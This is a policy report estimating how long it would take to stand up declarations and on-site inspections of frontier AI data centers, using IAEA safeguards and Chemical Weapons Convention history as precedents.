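# How long it would take to set up declarations and inspections of AI data centers

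## What such a regime consists of, and when its clock starts and stops

Frontier AI systems are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day. A few companies, most of them American or Chinese, train them in very large data centers, and major powers increasingly treat the systems as a national security priority. Rival states could check each other's frontier AI work using a method from arms control. Each state would submit a declaration, a formal list of its large computing sites and the equipment in them, and let inspectors visit those sites to check that the list is accurate. A verification regime consists of the declarations, the visits, the inspectors and the rules the inspectors work under.

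No group of states has such a regime as of early December 2026. The United States and China have a formal AI dialogue and an emergency channel for incidents, according to Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026). After their presidents met in Shenzhen in November, the AI agreement that the US Treasury Secretary reported was about human involvement in military decisions (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission have called for mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body, but this is still a proposal (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, September 2026). A White House accord is set to bring external auditors into American AI companies, with a target date of December 31 (CNA, *US administration officials met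 with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026), but that accord is between a government and its own firms.

The time needed to build a regime matters because delay probably makes the task harder. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) warn that the longer states wait, the more AI hardware will spread and the more bottlenecks in its supply will loosen. The paper is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of AI far beyond human ability. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such a treaty does not exist, but their draft sets numbers and deadlines for steps that are usually left vague.

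### Inside a frontier AI data center

The valuable part of the building is its AI chips, processors that carry out many simple calculations in parallel. Their speed is usually measured against NVIDIA's H100, which performs about 989 trillion operations a second in a common 16-bit number format. A site's capacity in H100-equivalents is its total speed divided by the speed of one H100.

Technicians mount the chips in servers, often eight to a server, and stack the servers in tall metal cabinets called racks. In some newer designs, such as NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72, which holds 72 chips, a whole rack works as one machine. Networking equipment links the racks so that thousands of chips can work on one job. A set of chips linked this way is called an AI cluster. The building also contains power supplies for the racks and cooling equipment, which is needed because chips turn nearly all the electricity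 they use into heat.

Training creates or changes an AI model by adjusting the billions of internal numbers that determine its behavior. Inference is running a finished model, for instance to answer a user's question. According to MIRI's *Summary* of its work on verification, most chips that can do inference can also train, so looking at the hardware does not show which of the two is happening.

### Why states would start with large clusters

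The core argument for starting with hardware is that a cluster can't be carried across a border on a disk, as a model's code and data can. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, adds that computing power is necessary for frontier AI, easy to measure and concentrated in a few companies, with TSMC of Taiwan making roughly 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

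Large clusters should also be easier to find. Scher and colleagues estimate that sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At the same price per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would cost about $3 billion, excluding the building. They argue that sites above that size are hard to hide because of their physical footprint and power draw, and that intelligence agencies probably know where the large ones are. Keeping the list short also helps politically, because companies fear for their trade secrets. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recommends inspecting only the largest clusters partly for this reason.

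Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect a state that wanted to evade a ban to spread a training run over many smaller sites, of perhaps 5,000 chips each, rather than build one conspicuous site. Inspectors would also have to watch smaller clusters over time, because algorithms improve. If the computation needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year, the historical trend that the MIRI draft relies on, then inspectors who began by watching clusters of 100,000 H100-equivalents would have to watch clusters of about 11,000 two years later to cover training runs that reach the same capability.

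The время needed for setup depends heavily on the declaration threshold, the cluster size above which a state must declare a site. The MIRI draft sets it at 16 H100-equivalents, low enough to catch three ordinary eight-chip servers in one building. Sites that are hard to hide are more than 6,000 times larger. With a high threshold, states could compile and check the short list of sites quickly. Lowering it would make the list much harder to evade but also much slower to finish.

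### The four jobs

One job is compiling the declarations, which requires a government to find out who owns the clusters above the threshold, collect the details and hand over a register. In the MIRI draft, the register lists the location, type and quantity of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and the links between them. It is due 120 days after the treaty enters into force and must be updated at least every 90 days. Writing in 2024, Scher and Thiergart knew of no central tracking of the millions of AI chips already in the world, but they rated a registry of chip owners and locations as highly feasible in under a year.

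Another job is to staff an inspectorate, the body that employs, trains and sends the inspectors. The inspectors need the skills, equipment and legal authority to enter a site. States can create an international body or use their own officials, as Washington and Moscow did under the missile treaties of 1987 and 1991. A new international body requires further political steps before it can recruit anybody. Under the MIRI draft, for example, an Executive Council of the United States and China must appoint a Director-General and adopt a budget by consensus before a technical body of seven divisions could fill its posts.

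The parties also have to agree on access rules, which set how much notice a host gets, which rooms inspectors may enter, what instruments they may carry and how the host may protect its secrets, an arrangement known as managed access. General rules go into the treaty or its annexes, and a facility agreement can then settle the details for a particular site. Some rules are simple to write. The MIRI draft bars inspectors from taking storage devices or data out of a facility where they are monitoring a training run, and suggests that they should be able to reach any declared cluster within 12 hours of landing at an international airport. Other rules, such as how close an inspector may come to a working rack, involve commercial and military secrets and could take far longer to agree on.

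Inspectors then carry out baseline inspections, the first visits to the declared sites. In the low-tech version that Scher and Thiergart describe, they count the chips, check that a random sample of the declared ones is present, and if necessary leave cameras so that nobody can move chips out unnoticed. This gives the other side an inventory it has reason to believe. Later visits under the same rules are routine inspections. A challenge inspection is a short-notice visit, possibly to an undeclared site, that a state requests because it suspects a violation.

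Declarations, staffing and access rules can proceed at the same time. A baseline inspection needs something from each, so the date of the first visit depends on whichever takes longest. The length of the first round of inspections is the number of sites times the length of a visit, divided by the number of teams. Five teams would need twelve weeks to inspect sixty sites at a week each.

The jobs depend on one another. States need a rough count of sites to know how many inspectors to hire, so the declaration threshold is the first decision to make. They also can't fully train inspectors until the access rules define what inspectors will be allowed to do. States in a hurry could stagger the work by sending borrowed staff to a few well-known sites while the register is still incomplete.

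### When the clock starts and stops

Stand-up time is the time from a stated starting point to a stated point at which the regime counts as working. No one can say how long setup would take without specifying both points.

The clock could start at the political decision, at signature, or at entry into force. At the political decision, leaders have agreed that they want a regime, but negotiators have not yet written it. At signature, the text exists but usually does not yet bind anyone. The treaty becomes binding when it enters into force, usually after national legislatures have approved it, and most treaty deadlines run from that day.

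The gaps between these points can be longer than the work itself. Scher and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the START treaty on strategic nuclear arms, on and off, for nine years; they signed it in 1991 and it entered into force in 1994. Put the MIRI draft on that schedule and its 120-day deadline for declarations would fall about three years and eight months after signature, and more than twelve years after talks began. All three figures would describe the same regime. (States could of course use the wait to prepare, which would make the 120 days easier to meet.)

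The choice of starting point can also make a past inspection regime look slower to set up than it was. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* treats on-site inspection as a long-term goal, citing the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose model inspection agreement came thirteen years after the agency's founding. But that agreement was written for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it came only a year or two after the treaty entered into force in 1970.

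The end of the clock is just as open, and each candidate leaves something unsettled.

| End of the clock | What has happened by then | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| First declaration | A state has handed over its list | Whether the list is true |
| First visit | Inspectors have entered one declared site | The state of all the other sites |
| All declared sites visited | The round of baseline inspections is complete | Whether undeclared sites exist |
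| Confidence that nothing large is missing | Each state is satisfied that no big cluster is off the list | Small or scattered clusters |

Only the last of these has no calendar date. It is a judgment each state makes for itself, and visits to declared sites contribute little to it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem into two tasks: showing that all the work done in known data centers is accounted for, and showing that nobody has hidden data centers or large scattered collections of chips. Evidence on hidden sites has to come from sources other than these visits, such as chip sales records, whistleblowers and national technical means (the treaty term for a state's own satellites and other intelligence sources).

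How useful that evidence is depends on what "large" means. Scher and Thiergart think a search for secret data centers might work for sites with more than 50,000 AI chips, but they would not base a regime on it and prefer to track chips from the factory onwards. Finding secret data centers is also understudied. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sorts existing proposals by the part of the problem they address and finds that they focus more on controlling declared capacity than on finding undeclared capacity.

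### Making capacity visible, or limiting its use

The right end point depends on what the agreement is for. A transparency regime only has to show each state where the other's large clusters are and how big they are, which inspectors can establish by counting. A regime that limits training also has to show what the chips are doing. That requires chip-use verification, or methods for telling permitted work from forbidden work.

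Counting chips is not enough to enforce a limit on training runs. The MIRI draft bans runs above 10²⁴ operations. A cluster of 100,000 H100s could perform that many in under three hours at full speed, or under six at half speed. Inspectors could find every declared chip in place on Monday and again on Friday, even if the operator had broken the limit several times in between. If the limit were 10²⁷ operations, the same cluster would need almost four months at full speed to reach it, so regular visits could catch a run in progress, provided the inspectors could recognize one.

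Recognizing a violation is the weak point of such a regime. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) sorts 20 mechanisms by feasibility. Most of those that rate highly support monitoring or administrative enforcement, while the ones a treaty would need most, such as meters built into the chip and proofs of what a training run involved, are still in research and development. Baker and colleagues likewise expect that states could evade the technical methods until much more of that work is done. They expect methods that rely on people, such as interviews and whistleblower protections, to be ready sooner because they need little preparation, but how well these would work is unclear. For the early period, the MIRI draft relies instead on giving inspectors continuous physical access to the chips, which demands far more of the host than a visit to count them.

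A state could therefore have a working transparency regime and still be years from one that could police a limit. This accounts for much of the spread in published estimates, which run from almost immediately to a few years. MIRI's short estimate is for inspectors to count chips and set up cameras with current technology, once the states concerned have agreed to let them in. The longer estimate, from *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), is for checks on how data centers develop and deploy AI. One of the paper's schemes would require new verification hardware inside those data centers and a separate, mutually verified facility to analyze the results.

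## How long nuclear safeguards took to reach working order

Inspectors from the IAEA, the UN's nuclear watchdog, have visited states' nuclear sites since 1962. Under the agency's system, called safeguards, a state keeps accounts of its uranium and plutonium and reports them to the agency, which uses inspections, seals and cameras to detect whether any has gone into weapons. A regime for AI clusters would start in much the same way.

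The International Atomic Energy Agency carried out its first inspection five years after it was founded. When South Africa joined the safeguards system in 1991, inspections began about two months after its agreement took effect. This was faster mostly because the agency had by then written rules, trained inspectors and drafted a model agreement.

### Five years to a first inspection

The IAEA began work in 1957 with hardly any plan for safeguards. In *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, Fischer, a former senior official of the agency, blames wide disagreement among the West, the Soviet Union and several leading developing countries over what safeguards should cover. Fischer recounts that in June 1958 India, with Soviet backing, proposed that the agency put off setting up a safeguards division. The Board of Governors, a group of member states that runs the agency, rejected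 the proposal by 17 votes to 6. A month later, a Canadian physicist became the division's director and first member.

The division had no general rules to apply at first, so in January 1959 the Board debated for several days before approving one-off safeguards for a Japanese research reactor that would run on Canadian uranium. Repeating that debate for every reactor would have been impractical, so the agency's staff drafted standard rules that May. The draft went through a committee of the Board, a committee of experts and the General Conference of all members before the Board gave final approval on 31 January 1961. The process took twenty months, and the rules covered only reactors of up to 100 megawatts of heat, which in practice meant research reactors.

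The Board spent eighteen months on a separate document about inspectors and approved it in June 1961. A host state had to approve each inspector by name and could withdraw its approval. The agency had to give at least a week's notice of an ordinary visit, and the host chose the inspectors' routes into and around the country. Fischer writes that the idea of foreign inspectors shocked many governments, which feared military and commercial espionage because nuclear sites held some of the most advanced research and industry of the day.

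The first inspection, in 1962, checked the design of a small research reactor in Norway. The Board had approved the rules for inspectors at most eighteen months earlier, so most of the five years before the inspection had gone on arguing about rules.

The agency extended the rules in stages, first to larger reactors, then to plants that separate plutonium from used fuel (1966), and finally to plants that make fuel (1968). The pace depended largely on politics. The Soviet Union opposed safeguards until June 1963, when it switched sides. Fischer attributes the switch mainly to Soviet worry about West Germany's nuclear program. A working group finished the next rewrite of the rules in only a year. By mid-1970 the agency had agreements with 32 states that covered 78 reactors and four other plants.

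### A model agreement in nine months

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) entered into force on 5 March 1970 and made the task much larger. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept safeguards on all the nuclear material in their peaceful programs, whereas the older agreements had covered only particular reactors or shipments of fuel. Each of these states now needed a new agreement with the IAEA, and the agency needed a standard text to negotiate from.

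A committee open to all member states first met on 12 June 1970 and finished almost nine months later, on 10 March 1971. Forty-eight states took part. The committee produced a 116-paragraph outline, usually known by its document number, INFCIRC/153, and the Board approved it promptly.

The committee took only nine months to agree on a text that so many states had to accept, but it built on earlier work. Experts had been studying since 1967 how to account for material across a whole country's nuclear industry. The agency's staff had written a complete draft and tried it out in a practice negotiation with Finland, and inspectors had eight years of experience under the older rules. The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted the system to work, and the treaty's deadlines were already running. The model agreement took about four years, counting from the start of the expert studies.

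The hardest arguments were about access. The United States, the Soviet Union and Canada wanted broad rights for inspectors, while the industrial states that would be inspected wanted limits. Under the compromise, inspectors on routine visits may go only to agreed "strategic points" in a plant, but there must be enough points for the agency to follow all the material. Inspectors get much freer access when verifying a state's first report.

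The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), the published form of INFCIRC/153, also contains several provisions for protecting secrets. A state can have inspectors read sensitive design documents on its own premises, so that no copy leaves the country. It can also ask for a separate accounting zone around a commercially sensitive step in a process. Exemptions serve as the counterpart of a declaration threshold. For example, a state may ask to exempt up to ten metric tons of natural uranium, and mines are outside the inspection system altogether.

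### The deadlines, and how long states really took

Under INFCIRC/153, a state must send an initial report on all its nuclear material within 30 days of the end of the month in which its own agreement enters into force. This gives it between one and two months, much less than the 120 days in the MIRI draft.

The state and the agency must also make "every effort" to finish their subsidiary arrangements within 90 days. These set out how the general procedures will work in that country, and they include a facility attachment for each plant, the nuclear version of a facility agreement. The agency may start checking the state's initial report as soon as it receives it, even if the arrangements are unfinished. It does this through "ad hoc inspections", which serve as baseline inspections.

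The treaty required states that had already ratified it to open negotiations with the IAEA by 1 September 1970 and conclude an agreement within eighteen months of starting, or by about March 1972 at the latest. By mid-1971 the agency was negotiating 29 agreements. Some of the most important states joined much later.

Five of these states, West Germany among them, belonged to Euratom, the European nuclear community, which already had its own inspectors. They wanted Euratom to apply the safeguards and the IAEA only to spot-check its work. The two bodies eventually agreed that both would inspect, and signed an agreement in April 1973. The five states ratified the NPT in May 1975, but some of them still had to change their laws before IAEA inspectors could enter their plants, so the agreement did not enter into force until 21 February 1977. Arguments over important facility attachments lasted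 until March 1979.

Japan was determined to get the same terms as Euratom, because it feared discrimination. Its agreement entered into force on 2 December 1977.

It would be unfair to say that these six states simply missed the treaty's deadline. They refused to ratify the treaty until they knew what inspections they would have to accept, and until they ratified, the deadline did not bind them. The wait looks far shorter when counted from each party's own ratification:

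| Party | From the NPT's entry into force to a working agreement | From the party's own ratification or accession |
|---|---|---|
| Euratom's five states | Almost 7 years | Nearly 22 months |
| Japan | 7 years 9 months | Just under 18 months |
| South Africa | 21 years 6 months | 68 days |

The treaty did not require states that already had nuclear weapons to accept IAEA inspections, but they later volunteered some of their civilian plants. These cases may be the closest to AI, where the leading powers would themselves be inspected. The United States signed its agreement in November 1977, and it entered into force in December 1980, according to the Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation's *Application of Safeguards in the United States*. The Soviet Union announced in June 1982 that it would accept inspections, and its agreement took effect in June 1985. Each process took about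 three years, though the American period is measured from signature and the Soviet one from a political announcement.

### What inspectors of declared sites missed

Inspectors under INFCIRC/153 mostly checked material that a state had declared. The text also allowed special inspections elsewhere, but only with the state's consent or if the Board decided the matter was urgent.

Inspectors in Iraq missed a secret weapons program at a site they visited regularly. Iraq's safeguards agreement had been in force since February 1972, and the inspectors went to the reactors at one end of Tuwaitha, a large nuclear center near Baghdad. Important parts of the weapons program occupied much of the rest of the site, behind a high bank of earth. Fischer doubts that more inquisitive inspectors would have learned much more, since only a low flight over the site would have revealed its extent. The program came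 to light in 1991, after Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, when the UN Security Council gave inspectors far wider powers.

Fischer also criticizes the agency for basing the number of inspections on the amount of material at each Iraqi reactor, because a government in a hurry to build a bomb would pool all its material. According to reports in 1995, Iraq had planned to do this during the war. An AI inspectorate would face the same problem if it based the number of visits to each cluster on that cluster alone, because an operator can move chips from several sites to one.

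After the discoveries in Iraq, the agency widened its goal. According to an IAEA booklet, it should give credible assurance about "the absence of undeclared material and activities" as well as about what states declare. The Additional Protocol provides the legal basis for this by requiring states to report more and giving inspectors more access, including at short notice. The Board approved it in May 1997, six years after those discoveries and forty years after the agency's founding. Each state still has to accept the protocol separately before it is bound by it.

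Existing agreements could be just as hard to update. In 1981 the agency's Director General told the Board that his inspectors could no longer verify the use of fuel at a Pakistani power reactor. Pakistan had begun to make its own fuel, so the agency could no longer tell from Canadian shipments how much was going into the reactor. Pakistan objected to extra checks, saying that its agreement did not provide for them, and gave way only after the Director General's report put pressure on it.

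### Two years to check one country's list

South Africa is the best documented case of inspectors checking whether a declaration was complete. The country joined the NPT on 10 July 1991 and had a safeguards agreement by 16 September, which a United Nations document describes as "record time". It delivered its initial report on 30 October, the last day allowed, and inspections began in November.

The paperwork soon fell behind schedule, but inspections went ahead. The general part of the subsidiary arrangements should have taken 90 days but took eleven months. Two years after the agreement entered into force, only six of fourteen facility attachments were in effect. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) reports 22 missions and more than 150 inspections of individual sites by September 1993.

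Member states had also asked the agency to verify that the list was complete, and it assigned a team of senior safeguards staff to do so. The team mainly checked the balance of uranium-235, the isotope that bombs need. An enrichment plant splits natural uranium into a product with more uranium-235 and a leftover with less, so the uranium-235 going in should equal the total coming out. According to the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992), the team also compared the declared output with operating records, including the plant's electricity use, and took samples from buildings and their surroundings. The team was also lucky that many of South Africa's records went back to the mid-1970s, since INFCIRC/153 requires states to keep records for only five years.

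The balances showed discrepancies at both of the country's enrichment plants. The team thought poor bookkeeping might explain them, since the operators had seen little financial value in the leftover uranium and had not measured it carefully. In September 1992 the team reported that it had found no evidence that the list of sites or the inventory of material was incomplete.

Six months later, on 24 March 1993, President de Klerk announced that South Africa had built nuclear weapons. It had finished six and made the uranium core for a seventh before dismantling them all. The team had even visited the site in the Kalahari desert where the government had dug two shafts for nuclear tests in the 1970s. In its 1992 report, the team described a metal building with a large concrete ramp on the floor and reported no evidence of testing.

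The team's conclusion about the material still held after the announcement. South Africa had melted down the uranium from its weapons and returned it to its civilian nuclear corporation ten days before the agreement took effect, so the initial report could include it. But inspectors had checked the report for most of a year without learning that the country had once had nuclear weapons.

After the weapons program became public, the team made further visits and worked through thousands of records. By September 1993 it was satisfied that the plant that had supplied the weapons had not made more highly enriched uranium than South Africa had declared. It had not yet explained the discrepancy at the other plant. Reaching this point took 22 months from the initial report, in a country with only a few important nuclear sites and a government that let the team go wherever it asked.

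### The inspectorate behind the inspections

The agency that carried out this work had been growing for more than thirty years. According to Fischer, its total staff rose from 424 in 1959 to 1,081 in 1970 and 2,175 in 1990. These figures include clerical workers and, in later years, maintenance workers, and they do not show how many people were inspectors. Spending on safeguards is a better guide to the early build-up. It rose from $354,000 in 1965 to about $1.27 million in 1970, before most of the NPT work had begun.

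The IAEA held its first formal training course for inspectors in 1969, seven years after the first inspection. By then, inspectors had already inspected a plant for reprocessing used fuel. The agency could manage without formal training for that long because it began with a handful of small reactors. An AI inspectorate would not have this easier start if its first assignment were a cluster of 100,000 chips.

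The current workload is much larger. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) puts it at about 3,000 verification activities a year across more than 1,300 facilities, or a little over two per facility on average.

### Waiting for consent in 2026

Even an experienced, well-staffed inspectorate cannot inspect sites that a government keeps closed to it. Iran's safeguards agreement has been in force since 15 May 1974 (IAEA, 1974). Yet in June 2026, a year after Israel launched a twelve-day war against it, Iran was still blocking inspectors from its enrichment sites (Gambrell, 2026). Those sites are thought to hold enough highly enriched uranium for as many as ten weapons.

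An interim peace deal between Iran and the United States could allow inspectors to return. The IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, pointed out that both presidents had signed a memorandum putting the agency in charge of supervising the nuclear material, and he said inspections were "going to happen", perhaps within days. The day before, the two governments had contradicted each other about the inspections. When inspectors could enter depended on a political settlement, and the agency could not speed that up by preparing.

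The dispute over Saudi Arabia is about how much access to ask for. *IAEA chief says planned US-Saudi nuclear deal 'very satisfactory' on inspections* (Murphy, 2026) reported on 18 November that a planned civilian nuclear cooperation agreement would not require the kingdom to accept the Additional Protocol. Saudi Arabia had recently accepted a standard safeguards agreement, which covers declared sites. Grossi was satisfied with the inspection terms, but nonproliferation experts criticized the deal for not barring Saudi Arabia from enriching uranium or reprocessing used fuel. US lawmakers had yet to approve it. Almost thirty years after the Board approved the Additional Protocol, governments are still negotiating over whether a new nuclear program needs it.

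### Which delays would recur for AI

Disputes about access would almost certainly recur. Governments in 1961 worried that foreigners would steal secrets from their most advanced industry, and an AI company could raise the same objection today with better reason, since a finished model fits on a disk. Negotiators could save time by borrowing from INFCIRC/153, especially its rules on naming inspectors and reading sensitive documents on site, but they would still have to decide what an inspector may see inside a data center, for which the nuclear text has no ready answer.

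Rivals would also wait for each other. Japan held out for the same terms as Euratom, and the United States and China would each be unlikely to accept inspections that the other had avoided. National law could add time, as it did in Europe between 1975 and 1977. Private companies own most of the large clusters, so officials would need legal authority to bring in foreign inspectors. Site-by-site agreements would probably run late too. South Africa's experience suggests that giving inspectors the right to start work before those agreements are finished would be a simple remedy.

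Other delays came from the difficulty of measuring nuclear material. Much of it passes through plants as liquid, gas or powder, and no instrument measures it perfectly. When ten inspectors tested their methods at an American reprocessing plant in 1967, up to 0.3% of the material remained unaccounted for. The same difficulty took up much of the time spent on South Africa's list, which involved fifteen years of poor measurements. Chips are separate objects, and many carry serial numbers, so a missing chip would appear as a gap in a list rather than a measurement error. In this respect, chips are more like the fuel rods in a reactor, which the IAEA learned to check early on.

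Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that inspection procedures for chemical weapons have barely changed since 1997, while AI capabilities advance in cycles of 6 to 24 months. The IAEA took almost two years to write its first rules for small reactors. At that pace, an AI inspectorate's rules could be out of date by the time they were approved. Pakistan's objection in 1981 shows the problem with an agreement that has no way to add new checks.

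South Africa went from agreement to first inspection in two months, which is a fair target for a country that joins an AI regime once it is running. The founding members would be closer to where the IAEA was in 1957, with rules still to write and inspectors still to hire.

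## How long chemical industry inspections took to begin

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans making or possessing chemical weapons, and international inspectors visit private chemical plants to check that nobody is making them. States began signing the treaty in January 1993. Inspections started in June 1997, about a month after it entered into force, and inspectors reached the first ordinary commercial plants that November. They did not enter commercial plants in the United States until 2000.

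Slow ratification caused most of the delay before 1997. Most of the American delay after that was the time it took to pass a law and write regulations.

### Why chemical plants are the closest precedent

Earlier arms control treaties mostly limited weapons that governments owned. The Chemical Weapons Convention also covers "dual-use" chemicals, which have commercial uses but can be turned into poison gas. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used to make both ballpoint ink and mustard gas. Satellite images can't show which of the two a factory is making, so inspectors have to go inside. The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a study for the US Congress, called the treaty's inspections of commercial plants unprecedented.

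American chemical companies supported the treaty but feared for their trade secrets, since inspection teams could include people from rival countries. The study suggested that inspections might add only slightly to the risk, because there were many other ways to spy on a company. AI data centers raise much the same problem, because they are also usually private and do legitimate work.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend the treaty's inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), as the institutional model for an AI inspectorate, especially in how it involves industry. They also point out that the comparison is limited because sarin, a nerve agent, has no civilian use, so finding it is enough to show a violation, whereas the same AI chips can be used to train a medical model or a cyberweapon. The chemical treaty is therefore a better guide to how long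 it takes to get inspectors into private buildings than to what they could conclude once inside.

### Trial inspections before signature

States negotiated the treaty in Geneva for about two decades. Before they finished, some governments tested the draft rules by holding trial inspections at home. Documents of the Conference on Disarmament, which hosted the talks, list reports from Egypt and from France, which had already held two trials. Iran's report followed in August 1990. In February 1992, Australia submitted a report on a trial at a plant in one of the lower-risk categories, along with a survey of its chemical industry.

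According to Greco's *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (1991), the trials prepared governments for their future duties and showed negotiators where the draft needed work. Negotiators also met regularly with chemical industry associations, which submitted joint proposals on inspections in June 1991. Greco thought industry's involvement would help build domestic support for the treaty.

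Governments could hold similar trials at data centers now, without a treaty. One government and one willing company could find out how long it takes to count the chips in a hall, or which screens the operator would want to cover.

### Four years of preparation

The signatories set up a Preparatory Commission on 13 January 1993, and it first met the following month. Its job was to have an inspectorate ready when the treaty entered into force. Expert groups worked on equipment, training, industry declarations, confidentiality and many other subjects, and the Commission made every decision by consensus.

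The OPCW Preparatory Commission's *Final Report* (1997) describes a two-phase plan. In the first phase, a staff of up to 123 supported the expert groups and prepared for inspections. The second would begin when the 65th state ratified, because the treaty would enter into force 180 days after that. The Commission therefore did not have to pay a full staff during the years it waited for ratifications.

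Hungary was among the last of the 65 states that had to ratify the Chemical Weapons Convention before it could enter into force. The OPCW Preparatory Commission dates the 65th ratification to 31 October 1996. The authorized staff then rose to 229, and a separate budget of 30.4 million Dutch guilders took effect. By 11 April 1997, less than three weeks before the convention entered into force, the Commission had filled 175 of the 229 posts.

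Inspector training began about ten weeks after the 65th ratification. According to the OPCW's *Training of Group C Inspectors* (2004), 148 candidates trained for 20 weeks, from 12 January to 20 May 1997, finishing three weeks after the treaty entered into force. Few candidates had any experience of chemical weapons, so the organizers relied on countries with such experience or with programs to protect against these weapons. Much of the training took place in 14 countries.

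135 trainees completed the course. The new organization hired the 111 who came from countries that had ratified, and 14 of the other 24 joined later in 1997. A second group of 82 candidates trained for 21 weeks in early 1998. By 2004 the organization had cut the initial course to seven weeks, partly to save money. It could do this because new inspectors could learn on the job from experienced colleagues, which the first group could not.

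The Commission also bought about 15,000 items of equipment, set up a laboratory and drafted procedures for inspecting several kinds of site. But after four years its members still disagreed on a list of approved inspection equipment, model facility agreements for chemical plants and detailed procedures for challenge inspections. They also hadn't settled how dilute a mixture had to be before a company could leave it out of its declaration. The member states' first conference approved an equipment list within four weeks of entry into force, though some of the other disputes continued.

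An AI preparatory commission could also start work as soon as the treaty is signed. It would probably have fewer members, which should make consensus easier, but they could still agree too slowly for rules that need frequent revision.

### How the schedules divide up the industry

The treaty sorts the chemicals of greatest concern into three lists, called schedules, according to how dangerous they are and how widely industry uses them. Schedule 1 contains chemical weapons such as sarin and mustard gas, and some of the ingredients used in the final stage of making them. The treaty permits these chemicals only in small amounts for research, medicine and protection against chemical attack. By the end of 1997, 19 states had declared a total of 24 Schedule 1 facilities, more than half of them for protective work.

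Schedule 2 covers chemicals that pose a significant risk but have some commercial uses. Schedule 3 covers chemicals made in large quantities for ordinary industry, though some, such as phosgene, have been used as weapons. A further category covers plants that make other organic chemicals, because their equipment might be adapted to make weapons.

A company must declare a plant once its annual output, or in some cases its use, of a listed chemical passes a set amount. The amount that makes the plant liable to routine inspection is usually higher, generally ten times as much, according to India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention. The treaty's rules for commercial plants work roughly as follows:

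| Type of plant | Declaration threshold per year | Inspection threshold per year | Minimum notice | Normal limit on a visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2 | 1 kilogram to 1 metric ton, depending on the chemical | Ten times the declaration threshold | 48 hours | 96 hours |
| Schedule 3 | 30 metric tons | 200 metric tons | 120 hours | 24 hours |
| Other organic chemicals | Usually 200 metric tons | 200 metric tons | 120 hours | 24 hours |

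The risk a Schedule 2 plant poses also determines how often inspectors return. Inspectors choose which lower-risk plants to visit partly at random, and the treaty limits how many visits a country must accept each year. Inspections of the last category, the largest by far, did not begin until the fourth year, which gave the new inspectorate time to inspect the more dangerous sites first.

An AI agreement could also use two thresholds. For instance, states might declare every cluster above 10,000 H100-equivalents but open only those above 100,000 to routine inspection. The other side would have a fairly complete list of clusters, and a small group of inspectors could still finish the first round quickly. But inspectors would need other evidence for the smaller clusters, where evasion is more likely.

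### Most declarations came late

Each member had 30 days from the treaty's entry into force on 29 April 1997 to send its initial declaration. Only 31 of the 87 members (36%) met the deadline, according to the OPCW's *Report of the Organisation on the Implementation of the Convention* (1998). By the end of 1997, membership had grown to 105, and 73 members had sent declarations, many of them incomplete.

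The treaty text had been public for more than four years before the deadline, and the Office of Technology Assessment had warned American companies in 1993 that the first deadlines were approaching. But governments still had to find every relevant business, including firms that only processed or consumed a listed chemical. The office expected smaller companies to be particularly hard to identify and notify, and it said the data companies already kept for management and regulation would not be enough.

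Planners had expected far more sites than states declared. For the 1997 budget, they assumed 950 Schedule 2 plants, 1,500 Schedule 3 plants and 15,000 plants making other organic chemicals. By the end of the year, states had declared 265, 394 and 3,589. Some members blamed missing and incomplete declarations for most of the gap, while others suspected that governments had overlooked companies that used the chemicals without making them. The inspectorate didn't have enough information to say who was right.

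The inspectorate also could not reconcile exporters' and importers' declarations for 91% of transfers of Schedule 2 chemicals and 92% of transfers of Schedule 3 chemicals. Sometimes the two declared amounts differed by a factor of ten or more. Any plan to check a register of AI chips against sales records could have the same problem. Serial numbers would help, but only if the seller and the buyer recorded them in the same way.

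Even the declarations that arrived were awkward to handle. A security audit had found weaknesses in the setup of the electronic document system, so staff had to keep confidential data out of it and work on paper. They spent much more time photocopying than planned. An AI inspectorate would hold the locations and inventories of the world's most valuable computing sites, so it would need secure storage before the first declaration arrived.

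### The first inspections

Inspectors could begin with the sites that states had declared, so late declarations did not hold up the whole regime. Between 1 June and 31 December 1997 they completed 125 inspections at 107 sites in 22 countries. They visited all 34 declared former weapons factories within the treaty's deadlines, all 24 Schedule 1 facilities by 2 November and 26 weapons storage sites by 11 November. They began visiting Schedule 2 plants in mid-November. By the end of the year they had completed four of those visits and had not visited any Schedule 3 plants.

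Inspectors spent 92% of their working days on weapons sites. Three plants in the United States were destroying weapons continuously, so inspectors had to be there permanently. The 28 inspections of Schedule 1 and 2 sites took 594 of the 7,565 inspector-days, an average of about 21 each. At the planned rate of six a month, inspecting the 104 declared Schedule 2 plants still waiting would have taken until about mid-1999.

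An AI inspectorate would have no weapons stockpiles to watch, so it could begin inspecting commercial sites sooner. But it would face a similar strain on its staff if an agreement required inspectors to be permanently present at the largest clusters. In 1997, the average chemical inspector spent 68 days on site in seven months, a rate close to the limit of 120 days a year that the organization's health and safety staff recommended.

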